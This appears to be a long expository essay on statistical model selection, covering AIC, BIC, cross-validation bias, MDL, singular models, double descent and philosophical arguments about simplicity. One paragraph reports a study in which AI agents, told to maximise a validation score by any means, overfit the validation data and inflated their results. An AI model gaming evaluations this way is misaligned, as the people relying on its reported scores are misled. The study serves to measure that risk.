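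Their correction asks how good the best of K equally good models would look by chance. Take each model's leave-one-out difference from a baseline and estimate the spread σ̂ of these differences from the upper half of them. If no candidate is truly better than the baseline, the best difference should be about

σ̂ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.5/K)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The multiplier is 0.67 for two models, 1.96 for 20 and 2.58 for 100. If the best difference is smaller than this, the analyst should treat the lead as chance. In forward search, McLatchie and Vehtari go further and subtract 1.5 times this amount at each such step. Subtracting it once would only bring the lead back to zero, and the chosen model is usually worse than that, for the reason given by the z² calculation.

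The figure of 1.5 is based on a single published example. In tests, the correction still located the point where further variables stopped helping, and on four real datasets it led to models that predicted better than the models with the highest uncorrected scores. It was too small when there were as many variables as readings and too large on one of the real datasets. The loo package now uses the same calculation. According to Stan's *loo_compare.R*, the source file for the package's comparison function, comparing more than 11 models can trigger a warning that the differences may be due to chance.

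*Nested cross-validation* is safer but slower. The analyst removes a tenth of the data, runs the entire search on the rest, scores the chosen model on the removed tenth, and repeats this for each of the other nine tenths. This measures how well the whole procedure predicts, including any error introduced by choosing a model. It takes ten full searches, and McLatchie and Vehtari report that a single one can take hours.

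### A model built from the data

In the extreme case, the analyst searches every member of a model and presents the best-scoring one as a separate model. After seven heads in ten tosses, someone could define a model whose only member is a coin that lands heads exactly 70% of the time. It has no free parameters, so AIC deducts nothing, and its score of −6.11 beats the fair coin's −6.93 and the −7.11 of the model it came from. The same trick works with any curve and with BIC, and it makes the penalty useless. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober raised this difficulty in 1994 and called it the *sub-family problem*.

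Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, explain Forster and Sober's answer, which starts with a kitchen scale that is right on average. If someone tosses a fair coin and adds 10 kilograms to the reading for heads or subtracts 10 for tails, the result is still right on average, but anyone who saw the coin land heads knows that this reading is too high. AIC is likewise right on average for a one-member model, but someone who knows that the member came from fitting these data knows that its score is too high.

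The size of the error can be worked out geometrically. For normal data with known noise, the possible curves can be represented as points in a space where distance is measured in standard errors. One arrow runs from the truth to the best-fitting curve, and another runs from the truth to the curve being scored. The score overstates that curve's predictive accuracy by the scalar product of the two arrows, which is large when they are long and point the same way. If the analyst fixed the curve in advance, noise is as likely to push the best fit away from it as towards it, so the product averages zero. If the curve is itself the best fit, the two arrows are the same and the product is their squared length, which averages k, the penalty that the relabelling removed.

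Fatollahi and Alishahi object that this answer casts doubt on too many scores. Suppose a theory had predicted, before any tosses, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time. After seven heads in ten tosses, the arrows would coincide just as before, and Forster and Sober's argument would make the theory's score suspect. But a theory that specifies a value in advance and matches the data deserves its high score. On their view, the two cases differ in why the analyst considered the 70% coin. AIC and BIC give reliable results only if the analyst has a positive reason, independent of the current data, for including each candidate. In Bayesian terms, a single curve that nobody had a reason to consider has prior probability zero, and no data can raise it.

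Writing the list of candidates in advance is not enough. An analyst could list 1,001 coins before the first toss, with chances of heads of 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, and count each as a model with no parameters. Choosing the best of them amounts to estimating the chance of heads without the penalty. Fatollahi and Alishahi's requirement excludes this list too, because the analyst has no reason for most of its members. But what counts as a reason is a matter of judgement. Scientists often get a good idea for a model by looking at the data, and they can still test it fairly on new data.

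### Reusing test data

One way to measure the danger of a search, as with the 1,001 coins, is to count the different final models that the data could have led to. Machine-learning researchers face this danger constantly, because they score thousands of models on the same held-out data and use each score to decide what to try next. Even so, improvements on old test sets have largely carried over to new ones, despite researchers' fears of heavy overfitting.

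Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested one explanation, that successful methods are simple to describe. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus improved a model over many attempts, guided by its scores on a validation set. Another copy of the agent then condensed the method into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh copy tried to rebuild the model from this prompt, using the training data but not the validation set. Across eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original or beat it at 38 of 41 stages. So little information fits into 32 tokens that the method could hardly have depended on quirks of the validation data.

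In another experiment, the agent learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best, and it did as well as when it saw exact scores. This feedback also lets the researchers count the possible sequences of improvements. With 50 attempts, there are about 14 million ways to place the first seven. The guaranteed margin of error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of this count, so for 5,000 validation examples it rises from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

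Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the method fail. They gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 stages, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. Fresh agents working from 128-token prompts could not reproduce any of these 38 results, or 6 of the other 64. The experiments therefore support the explanation for ordinary research, but they do not show that repeated testing is safe when someone is determined to exploit it. The guarantee also assumes that the language model had not learned the validation data in training, and the researchers could not fully rule out that it had.

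### Keeping more than one model

An analyst who cannot tell which model is best often doesn't have to choose. If one model contains the other, McLatchie and Vehtari suggest keeping the larger one, provided that its prior is sensible. A prior under which most effects are small limits the harm that a useless coefficient does to predictions. It also makes the candidates' predictions more similar, which reduces selection-induced bias.

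If neither model contains the other, the analyst can average their forecasts. *Bayesian model averaging* weights each model by its posterior probability. *Stacking* chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the highest leave-one-out score. For seven heads in ten tosses, suppose the model with an estimated chance of heads gets weight w and the fair coin gets 1 − w. The combined forecast gives a left-out head probability 0.5 + 0.136w and a left-out tail probability 0.5 − 0.227w. The total score is highest, at −6.81, when w = 0.44 and these probabilities are 0.56 and 0.40. The fair coin alone scores −6.93 and the estimated model −7.06. The combination's score is slightly too high because the same tosses were used to choose the weight.

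Bayesian model averaging gives the estimated model the same 44% here, but the two methods can differ sharply. With enough data, posterior probabilities usually settle on one model, even if every candidate is false and a mixture would forecast better. Averaging by leave-one-out scores lets near-duplicate models take weight from the others. Listing the estimated coin model four times under different names would raise its total weight from 47% to 78%. Stacking avoids this because a duplicate adds nothing to the combined forecast. Sivula and colleagues recommend averaging or stacking when no model is clearly best.

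When a small model is necessary, for example because each variable costs money to measure, Piironen and Vehtari recommend *projection*. The analyst builds the best full model available and looks for a smaller one that reproduces its forecasts. Fitting the smaller model's parameters to the full model's predictions instead of the noisy data leaves much less noise for the search to fit. In their comparison, this method overfitted far less than searching by cross-validation.

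### Checking the winner

The model with the best score may still be bad, so the analyst should also check it on its own. In a *posterior predictive check*, the analyst simulates new datasets from the fitted model and checks whether the real data look like them. The ten tosses from the section on marginal likelihood came out H, H, T, H, H, T, H, H, T, H, with a tail on every third toss. Neither coin model takes order into account, so comparing their scores could never reveal the pattern. Simulation could reveal it, because only four of the 120 ways to place three tails among ten tosses space them exactly three apart. But a 1 in 30 chance is weak evidence here, because we chose the pattern after seeing the tosses. A fair test would need new tosses.

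Checking a model's forecasts can change a comparison, as Vehtari and Bockting show with the reaction times of 18 people over several days of restricted sleep. One model gives each person a separate baseline, and a larger one also lets the effect of lost sleep differ between people. With normal noise, the larger model led by 14 units, with a standard error of 9.7. Vehtari and Bockting then checked where each reaction time fell within its leave-one-out forecast. If the forecasts were right, the readings would be spread evenly across the forecast distributions. For the larger model, too many fell near the middle and a few lay far out in the tails, because a handful of outliers had inflated the estimated noise for everyone. Replacing the normal noise with a longer-tailed distribution raised the larger model's score by 41 units. Its lead over the smaller model, refitted in the same way, grew to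 45, with a standard error of 8.6.

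## Models whose parameter count misstates their flexibility

AIC and BIC measure a model's complexity by counting its adjustable parameters. The count works well for least squares with a few coefficients, but it can greatly overstate or understate the flexibility of other models.

### One parameter for any number of points

In 1953 the physicist Enrico Fermi criticised one of Freeman Dyson's models by quoting the mathematician John von Neumann: "With four parameters I can fit an elephant." *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters* (Jin and Yuan, 2024) retells the story and cites Steven Piantadosi's argument that one parameter is always enough.

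The curve y = sin(θx) has only one parameter, yet some θ brings it as close as we like to any finite set of readings between −1 and 1, provided that no sum of integer multiples of the x-values equals zero unless all the multipliers are zero. The fit can fail when the x-values are evenly spaced. For example, any θ that makes the curve zero at x = 1 also makes it zero at x = 2, so the curve cannot pass near both (1, 0) and (2, 1).

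*Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) gives a one-parameter formula that does work for evenly spaced readings. If the readings lie between 0 and 1, the curve at x = 0, 1, 2 and so on is

y = sin²(2^(τx) φ)

where φ is the parameter and τ is a whole number fixed in advance. Write φ/π as a binary fraction. Multiplying it by 2^(τx) moves the binary point τx places to the right, and the digits to the left of the point have no effect because sin² repeats every π. The height at x therefore depends almost entirely on one block of τ digits, and the analyst can set each block to match one reading to within π/2^τ. With τ = 10 the error is at most 0.003, and 1,000 readings need a single number with 10,000 binary digits. The parameter is just the data written in another form.

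A similar model works for the ten coin tosses. Its one parameter θ is a number between 0 and 1, and it predicts heads with certainty on toss i if the i-th binary digit of θ is 1 and tails with certainty if it is 0. Every sequence has a θ that reproduces it, so the best fit scores 0 and AIC deducts 1. The result, −1, looks far better than the fair coin's −6.93, but the tosses do not determine the eleventh digit, so the next forecast is arbitrary. Akaike's derivation does not apply because the likelihood is nothing like a parabola. It equals 1 on an interval 1/1024 wide and 0 elsewhere. The marginal likelihood accounts for this flexibility correctly. With a flat prior on θ it is 1/1024, the same as for the fair coin and for the saturated model with ten parameters.

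### A hundred coefficients that barely move

The parameter count overstates the flexibility of *ridge regression*, which chooses coefficients to minimise the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. A larger λ keeps the coefficients closer to zero. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (Luo and Zhu, 2025) gives the classical degrees of freedom for ordinary least squares as the trace of the matrix that turns readings into fitted values. This trace equals the number of coefficients. The same calculation for ridge regression gives its effective number of parameters. By the covariance formula, this number exactly equals the optimism when the noise is normal with known size, the new readings have the same x-values, and the analyst chose λ in advance.

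Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated predictors, and the squared values of the j-th predictor add up to 1,000/j². Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares estimate of that predictor's coefficient by

(1,000/j²) / (1,000/j² + λ)

and the effective number of parameters is the sum of these 100 factors.

| λ | Factor for predictor 1 | Factor for predictor 10 | Effective number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
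| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 78.3 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 14.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 |

All four fits have 100 coefficients. With λ = 1,000, deducting 100 from the log score would overstate the penalty by about 99 units.

### When different parameters give the same predictions

In a *singular* model, the data cannot always determine the parameters, often because different values give identical predictions. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) lists neural networks, mixtures and hidden Markov models as examples and argues that any model designed to find hidden structure is likely to be singular.

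A mixture of two normal distributions, each with variance 1, has three parameters: the means μ₁ and μ₂ and the proportion α of readings that come from the first distribution. If all the readings come from a single such distribution centred on zero, the mixture matches it when both means are zero, whatever the value of α, and also when α = 1 and μ₁ = 0, whatever the value of μ₂.

When some parameters can change without changing a model's predictions, the log-likelihood is flat in some directions, and the expansion Akaike used to derive AIC is not valid. The derivation of BIC also fails, because it uses the area under a normal curve, √(2π/A), which is infinite when the curvature A is zero. WAIC does not require the curvature to be nonzero.

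Watanabe's replacement for BIC keeps its form but changes the coefficient of log n:

log marginal likelihood ≈ log-likelihood of the best member − λ log n

Here λ is the *learning coefficient*, not the ridge penalty. In a regular model it is k/2, as in BIC. In a singular model it is usually smaller, because many parameter values predict nearly as well as the best one, and averaging over the prior therefore worsens the log score less.

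For the mixture, we can work out λ one direction at a time. Moving both means together shifts the predictions directly, so n readings confine the shift to a range proportional to 1/√n, which adds the usual ½ log n to the penalty. Moving the means apart by a gap g, with the overall average fixed, mainly widens the distribution, adding α(1 − α)g² to its variance. The data confine g² to a range proportional to 1/√n, and so g to a range proportional to n^(−¼), which adds ¼ log n. The data barely constrain α, so it adds nothing. The learning coefficient λ is therefore ¾, compared with the 3/2 that BIC assumes.

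Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, checked this by simulating 200 datasets at each of several sizes n from 50 to 100 readings. They estimated the marginal likelihood with ten million draws from the prior. BIC predicts that twice the log marginal likelihood, measured relative to the truth, falls by 3 for each unit of log n. It fell by 2.98 when the data came from two well-separated groups, but by only 1.62 when the data came from one normal distribution, close to the 1.5 that a learning coefficient of ¾ implies.

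With 1,000 readings from one normal distribution, BIC deducts 6.9 units more from the mixture than from a single normal with unknown mean, while the learning coefficients imply a difference of only 1.7. If we ignore the terms that do not grow with n, these figures correspond to odds of 1,000 to 1 and 5.6 to 1 in favour of one group. BIC therefore greatly overstates the evidence for one group, although according to Drton and Plummer it still finds the right number of groups in many singular problems as data accumulate.

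Analysts cannot look up λ, because it depends on the unknown truth. Watanabe's criterion, WBIC, avoids the need for λ by averaging the log-likelihood over a posterior in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n. For the coin with seven heads in ten tosses, a regular model, WBIC gives −6.99 and BIC gives −7.26, while the exact log marginal likelihood is −7.19, so WBIC has no advantage there. Drton and Plummer's criterion, sBIC, averages the approximations that the different possible truths would imply. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) reports that sBIC can do better than WBIC when the learning coefficients are known, but few are. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) compares two nearly equivalent causal diagrams at a singular point. BIC favours the one with fewer links, while WBIC leaves them essentially tied.

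Singularities can also make the parameter count too low. Mitchell, Allman and Rhodes (2022), in *A generalized AIC for models with singularities and boundaries*, study models of how three species are related. A given gene can have any of three family trees. In one model, the tree matching the species' true history is at least as common as each of the other two, which are equally common. The model has one parameter, the frequency of the matching tree, but does not specify which tree matches. If all three trees are equally common, the fit can follow noise in any of three directions, and the effective number of parameters is 1.41. Specifying the matching tree in advance would reduce this to 0.5, because the fit could then follow noise in only one direction.

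### Minimum description length

The one-parameter model of the coin tosses is flexible because it can fit every possible sequence perfectly. *Minimum description length* (MDL), which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, turns this idea into a penalty. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, present its most fundamental version:

penalty = log of the sum, over all possible datasets, of the best fit to each one

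The penalty is the logarithm of the model's maximised likelihood summed over all possible datasets, or integrated if the data are continuous. A model containing one distribution has a sum of exactly 1, because its probabilities add up to one, so its penalty is zero. A model that can fit many different datasets closely has a larger sum and therefore a larger penalty.

For ten tosses of a coin with one unknown chance of heads, the 1,024 sequences contribute as follows.

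| Heads | Best-fitting chance of heads | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 2.000 |
| 1 or 9 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.775 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.604 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.534 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.502 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.246 |

The sum is 4.66, so the penalty is log 4.66, or 1.54. After seven heads the score is −6.11 − 1.54 = −7.65, which is 0.72 below the fair coin's. The penalty is larger than AIC's 1 and BIC's 1.15. It grows at the same rate as BIC's and reaches 3.70 with 1,000 tosses. If 540 of those are heads, the fair coin scores 0.49 higher under MDL.

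The one-parameter digit model and the ten-parameter saturated model can each fit any of the 1,024 sequences with probability 1. For both models, the maximized likelihoods therefore sum to 1,024, the penalty is ln 1,024 = 6.93, and the score equals the fair coin's. MDL depends only on which distributions a model contains, not on how many parameters index them.

The name comes from data compression, where a code can represent an outcome of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits. A code based on the fair coin needs ten bits for ten tosses. Dividing each best fit by 4.66 gives a probability distribution over sequences, and a code based on that distribution needs 11.03 bits for our ten tosses with seven heads.

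Grünwald and Roos show that in large samples the coin's MDL score matches the log marginal likelihood under Jeffreys' prior, even though MDL seems to need no prior. Jeffreys' prior gives extra weight to chances near 0 and 1. With ten tosses, the log marginal likelihood is −7.51 and the MDL score is −7.65.

The prior's influence returns when outcomes have no upper or lower limit. In the eight schools data, each result could in principle be any number, and the integral is infinite for both models. One remedy is to limit the true effects to a range, such as −100 to 100 points. The penalty is then 16.2 for no pooling and 3.0 for complete pooling, and complete pooling leads by 10.8 units. A wider range would increase that lead. A more general remedy is to multiply each likelihood by a weight that depends on the parameter value, which works much like a prior.

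*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects MDL with Watanabe's theory. It proves that a neural network's description length depends on a local version of the learning coefficient.

### Wallace's message length

Chris Wallace and David Boulton began developing a related method, *minimum message length* (MML), in 1968. The first part of an MML message states a theory, and the second encodes the data assuming the theory is true. The best theory gives the shortest total message. Stating a parameter more precisely lengthens the first part but shortens the second, so MML also determines how precisely to state the estimate.

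Dowe, Gardner and Oppy's *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians* describes the best codebook for 100 tosses with a flat prior. It contains only ten possible estimates of the chance of heads, and any result from 33 to 49 heads gives the estimate 0.41. For ten tosses, the same calculation gives four estimates: 0 for no heads, 0.25 for one to four, 0.7 for five to nine, and 1 for ten. The group of five to nine covers five of the eleven equally probable counts, so stating its estimate takes log(11/5), or 0.79 units. Our seven heads therefore have a total message length of 6.11 + 0.79 = 6.90, slightly shorter than the fair coin's 6.93. The mirror-image codebook is equally good on average, but it assigns seven heads to 0.75 and gives a length of 7.18, so with this few tosses the choice of codebook determines which model has the shorter message.

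Unlike MDL, MML requires a prior from the start, and it yields an estimate as well as a score. Dowe and colleagues argue that it beats AIC in every comparison they have made. One example is the Neyman-Scott problem, which has many objects and only a few measurements of each. If each object is measured twice, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the noise variance converges to half its true value as the number of objects grows. The number of parameters is then about half the number of measurements, and by the exact formula behind AICc, AIC's penalty is about half as large as it should be. This is a strong objection to using AIC with few data per parameter, but it does not show that the shortest message predicts best, since Dowe and colleagues treat finding the most probable theory as a separate goal from prediction.

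### Why the error can peak and then fall

Large neural networks often have more parameters than data points and fit their training data exactly, yet many predict well. As an analyst adds parameters, the error on new data may fall, rise to a peak when there are about as many parameters as data points, and then fall again. Researchers call this pattern *double descent*.

Fitting a line through the origin, y = bx, to a single noisy reading by least squares sets b to y/x, so the line passes through the reading. If x is 0.1, a noise error of 1 in y changes b by 10, and a forecast at x = 1 is wrong by 10.

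If y depends on several features, each with its own coefficient, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the reading exactly. The *minimum-norm* rule chooses the set whose squares have the smallest sum. It spreads the adjustment across all the features, and the coefficients become large only if every feature is close to zero at once, which is less likely with more features. If the features are independent standard normal variables and the noise variance is σ², the noise adds σ² to the average squared error of a new forecast with three features, but only 0.1σ² with twelve.

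The same happens with 100 readings. The table gives exact averages for independent standard normal features.

| Number of features | Error added by noise, in units of σ² | Share of the true signal lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | infinite | 0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% |

With 100 features, only one set of coefficients passes through all the readings, however large those coefficients have to be. With 1,000 features, many sets fit exactly, and noise does little harm to the one the rule selects. But the rule also spreads the true signal across all the features, so the forecast misses most of it. The earlier result that a saturated model has an average squared error of 2σ² applies only to new readings at the old x-values. At new x-values the error has no such limit, and Luo and Zhu note that optimism is greatest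 at the saturation threshold.

Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, ran an experiment with 512 labelled points, 20% label noise and between 16 and 4,096 randomly generated features, using 40 training sets for each number of features. Excess risk, the proportion of new cases misclassified beyond what the best possible rule would get wrong, was 0.034 with 64 features, rose to 0.33 with 528 and fell to 0.099 with 4,096. Despite this second descent, the 64-feature model made only about a third as many avoidable errors as the largest one. A small ridge penalty removed the peak.

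### When the larger model wins

The largest model can predict best if the signal is strong and spread across many features. Suppose that 200 independent features contribute equally to a signal whose variance is ten times the noise variance σ², and that there are 100 readings. A forecast that uses no features has an excess squared error of 10σ². Using between one and 98 of the features increases the error, because estimating their coefficients adds more error than the features remove. The minimum-norm fit with all 200 features matches every reading exactly and has an excess error of 6.0σ². If σ is known, it gains 2.0 log-score units per new reading over the forecast with no features. A well-chosen ridge penalty would lower the excess error slightly further, to about 5.7σ², so the larger model can also predict best without fitting the readings exactly.

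*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) compares a second-degree polynomial, a 15th-degree one, and a 15th-degree one with a penalty that increases with the power of x. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others at every sample size on three problems.

Wilson argues that an analyst should allow a very wide range of solutions and add a mild preference for simple ones, which Wilson calls a *soft inductive bias*. The analyst then prefers a straight line if it fits the data, but can still use higher powers if it doesn't. Wilson also disputes a well-known textbook example in which the marginal likelihood selects a polynomial of intermediate degree. The example's prior treats all the coefficients alike, which is the same fault as in Lotfi and colleagues' wave example.

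Under this view, a network's *effective dimension* matters more than its parameter count. The effective dimension is the sum we used for ridge regression, computed from the curvature of the training loss, so it measures how many directions in parameter space the data determine. Wilson reports that it closely tracks the second descent in both a neural network and a linear model.

Wilson also supports the argument with a guarantee that depends on how far the fitted model can be compressed. If the error of each forecast lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

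average error on new data ≤ average error on old data + √[(K log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2n)]

where K is the number of bits needed to describe the fitted model. For a model that compresses to 100,000 bits after training on a million cases, the last term is 0.19 at 95% confidence, however many parameters the model has. For the one-parameter curve that stores ten bits per reading, it is 1.86 and guarantees nothing. The bound explains why very large models can predict well, but like the PAC-Bayes bounds, it cannot rank two models.

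Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, argue that double descent is compatible with Occam's razor because, although averaging over the prior favours smaller models, the prior on a large model's parameters can still make its forecasts good. They illustrate this with polynomials fitted to 20 noisy readings of a sine wave. Degree 5 follows the wave well, degree 20 swings wildly between the readings, and a minimum-norm fit of degree 50 predicts better than degree 20. They conclude that over-parameterising yields a good model "for free". But degree 20 is near the peak in test error, so beating it is a weaker test than beating degree 5, which they call the classical optimum. They also state that the marginal likelihood always favours models with fewer dimensions, but in the coin example the saturated model ties with the fair coin.

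### Scores for models that fit exactly

AIC and BIC are particularly misleading among models that fit the training data exactly. If the noise level is fixed in advance, all such models have the same maximised likelihood, so their scores differ only in the penalty. Both criteria then select the model with the fewest parameters, which is the one at the peak in test error.

Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, build on a 2023 proposal, the *interpolating information criterion*. For the minimum-norm fit it is

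2 log‖θ*‖ + (1/n) log det(XXᵀ) − log n

and lower is better. Here θ* is the fitted coefficient vector, ‖θ*‖ is its length and X is the table of features with one row per reading. The first term penalises large coefficients. The second depends on the features alone. It stops an analyst from improving the score just by changing units, since multiplying every feature by ten divides the coefficients by ten and leaves the total unchanged. The number of parameters does not appear.

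We can derive the formula from the marginal likelihood by giving the coefficients a normal prior, choosing the prior's width to make the data most probable, and letting the noise shrink to zero. The criterion therefore uses the data to tune one setting of the prior, and it treats noisy readings as exact. Hu and Hodgkinson report that the criterion's terms help separate good exact fits from weak ones on real datasets. They add that WAIC and WBIC are unsuitable here because their justifications assume a lot of data and a small model.

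Nikolaou proposes a different test, which needs no held-out labels. The analyst trains each candidate separately on two halves of the data and chooses the one whose two versions agree most often on new inputs. If noisy labels influence a model's forecasts, those forecasts will change when the labels change. In 225 comparisons among six flexible learners, this rule chose models whose error was on average 0.55 percentage points above the best candidate's. The gap was 1.36 points for validation on a held-out fifth of the data and 0.56 for five-fold cross-validation, which took four times as much computation. But the rule fails when the candidates include rigid learners, because their two versions agree even when both are wrong. With such learners included, the rule's average gap was 7.5 points, against 2.0 for five-fold cross-validation.

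### What survives of the rule about saturated models

A model with about as many free parameters as data points still predicts badly if maximum likelihood alone chooses the parameters. This happens when 100 features are fitted to 100 readings, or when each coin toss gets its own probability of heads. But a perfect fit does not by itself imply bad forecasts. Nikolaou trained five learners on 4,096 points with noisy labels, and each matched 99.9% of its training labels.

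| Learner | Excess risk on new cases |
|---|---|
| Look-up table with a smoothed vote for new inputs | 0.001 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting (trees added one at a time) | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour (copies the closest training label) | 0.125 |
| Single full-depth decision tree | 0.131 |

The look-up table returns the memorised label for any input it has seen. For a new input, it takes a vote among all the training cases that share the one relevant feature, so a few wrong labels have little effect. A rule that takes a vote among about 64 neighbours and does not fit its training labels exactly also had an excess risk of 0.001, so the experiment does not show that memorising helps.

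Unlike classification error, the log score depends on how confident a model's forecasts are. A model that fits its training data exactly leaves no errors from which to estimate the noise, so the analyst needs other data to set that confidence. In Nikolaou's task, even the best possible rule misclassifies 15% of new cases. If the look-up table assigned a probability of 1 to every label it predicted, its log score would be minus infinity after the first error. With a probability of 85% on the same labels, it would average about −0.42 per case.

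## What the criteria do and do not justify about simplicity

Forster and Sober (1994) argued that, because of Akaike's result, the data themselves can favour a simpler family of curves. Philosophers had long held that data alone cannot show which shape of curve to choose, because curves of many different shapes can fit the same readings. They thought that prior beliefs, a background theory or a preference for simplicity had to decide.

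### The argument from predictive accuracy

Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The aim is to choose the family whose fitted member will have the highest expected log score on new data.
2. A family's fit to the data in hand overstates that score, and more flexible families overstate it more.
3. Under Akaike's conditions, the overstatement averages k, the number of adjustable parameters.
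4. The fit minus k is therefore right on average as an estimate of predictive accuracy, and an analyst can compute it from the data.
5. So the data can favour a smaller family even when a larger one fits better.

The criteria assume nothing about whether nature is simple. Given seven heads in ten tosses, AIC slightly favours a fair-coin model over one that estimates the chance of heads, regardless of how common fair coins are. This is also a limitation, because AIC does not use relevant knowledge about where the coin came from.

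The first premise assumes that new data come from the same source as the old. The third requires enough data for the estimates to be normally distributed around their best values. The fourth's guarantee holds only on average. Myrvold and Harper (2002) point out in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference* that the criterion can vary from sample to sample by more than the models differ, so the chosen model's score may be far from its real accuracy. Sober later conceded that Akaike's result does not by itself justify using AIC.

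The conclusion is about prediction, and a model that predicts better may still be false. If a coin's true chance of heads is 60%, the false fair-coin model still forecasts ten new tosses slightly better on average than a fitted chance of 70%. Sometimes only the truth matters. Norton (2021), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, imagines archaeologists who have mapped bone fragments at a site and want to know whether the fragments came from one source or two, when there may be no more fragments to predict.

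Forster and Sober were right to claim only predictive accuracy for AIC. Norton thinks that the usual account claims too little for AIC, because AIC's derivation assumes that the model contains the true distribution, which has the highest expected score. But AIC compares *fitted* members of the models, and these differ from the truth even when the model contains it. A model that contains the truth can therefore lose to one that does not, as the 60% coin shows.

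### Simplicity or background facts

Norton mainly objects that simplicity plays no part in Akaike's mathematics. Suppose three error-free readings lie at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x passes through all of them, but so do infinitely many cubics. Norton looks for a family in which the readings single out one curve by subtracting the number of parameters from the number of points hit and requiring a result of at least zero. Straight lines meet this requirement with 3 − 2 = 1, but cubics do not, since 3 − 4 = −1.

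This rule penalises parameters, although its only purpose was to find a unique curve. Its success also depends on the true curve. If that curve is a cubic, three points cannot identify it, and the line's good score is misleading. On Norton's view, AIC works in the same way. Akaike sought the best average performance over repeated samples, the penalty followed from assumptions about those samples, and readers then interpreted it as a reward for simplicity.

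Norton calls the assumption that the truth lies in the model the most powerful of these. That is too strong, because the penalty of k is exact even for linear models of the wrong shape if the noise is normal and its size is known. But the broader point holds, because the right penalty also depends on facts about the measurements, such as whether the stated error bars are correct.

Forster and Sober's argument requires only that the number of parameters helps to estimate predictive accuracy under certain conditions, not that nature prefers simplicity.

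In *Sober as a Judge*, Belot questions even the narrower claim, using two rules for estimating a coin's chance of heads. One takes the share of heads among all the tosses. The other takes the share after discarding every toss in a prime-numbered position. After H, T, T, H, T, the first rule gives 40%, while the second keeps only the first and fourth tosses and gives 100%. Both rules converge to the true chance in the long run, although only the second depends on the order of the tosses, so good long-run behaviour cannot show whether order matters.

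Belot notes that, with enough data, AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation choose the same models in a wide class of problems, although only AIC counts parameters. If AIC's success shows that parsimony matters, Belot argues, then cross-validation's success shows that it doesn't. Belot concludes that, as things stand, the verdict on parsimony is "not proven".

Cross-validation penalizes flexibility without counting parameters, and in large samples its penalty is usually close to AIC's. Flexibility therefore matters to prediction under either method. Belot is right that the parameter count has no special standing, as ridge regression shows. Predictive accuracy is a reason to prefer less flexible models when data are scarce, but it is a reason to prefer fewer parameters only when the parameter count measures flexibility well.

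### From curves to planets

Forster and Sober extended their argument to Copernican astronomy. In an Earth-centred system, each planet's model needs its own component to reproduce an effect of the Earth's yearly motion. Copernicus explained all of these components with a single orbit, the Earth's. His system therefore has fewer independent quantities to adjust, and they argued that it should predict better for the same reason that a line can predict better than a parabola.

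Norton calls this step an "overreach". AIC addresses the specific problem of finding a relation that random noise obscures, whereas the case for Copernicus did not essentially depend on noise. In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) reports a consensus that the lessons of model selection are limited in this way, and traces it to Norton, to Myrvold and Harper, and to a 1997 paper by the philosopher I. A. Kieseppä.

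Myrvold and Harper develop the objection using Kepler's law, which states that a planet's period is proportional to its distance from the Sun raised to the power 3/2. They compare it with a quartic polynomial, which has five adjustable coefficients, fitted by least squares to the six planets Kepler knew. By their figures, the quartic reproduces all six periods to within about half a day, while Kepler's law, with the Earth's orbit as the unit, misses Saturn's by about six weeks. The quartic will better predict new measurements of the same six planets, and AIC will favor it if the measurements are precise.

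The result reverses at other distances. Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, is about 19.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth and takes 84 years to orbit. Kepler's law gives 84 years, and the quartic gives about 170.

The expected log score measures performance on a repetition of the same experiment, so it does not reward accurate predictions under other conditions. Myrvold and Harper give a simulated example in which readings between x = −1 and x = 1 scatter around the curve 10e^(−x²). A constant plus four sine and cosine waves fits well in that range. But the waves repeat every two units, so at x = 2 the fitted curve is near 10 while the true curve is at 0.18.

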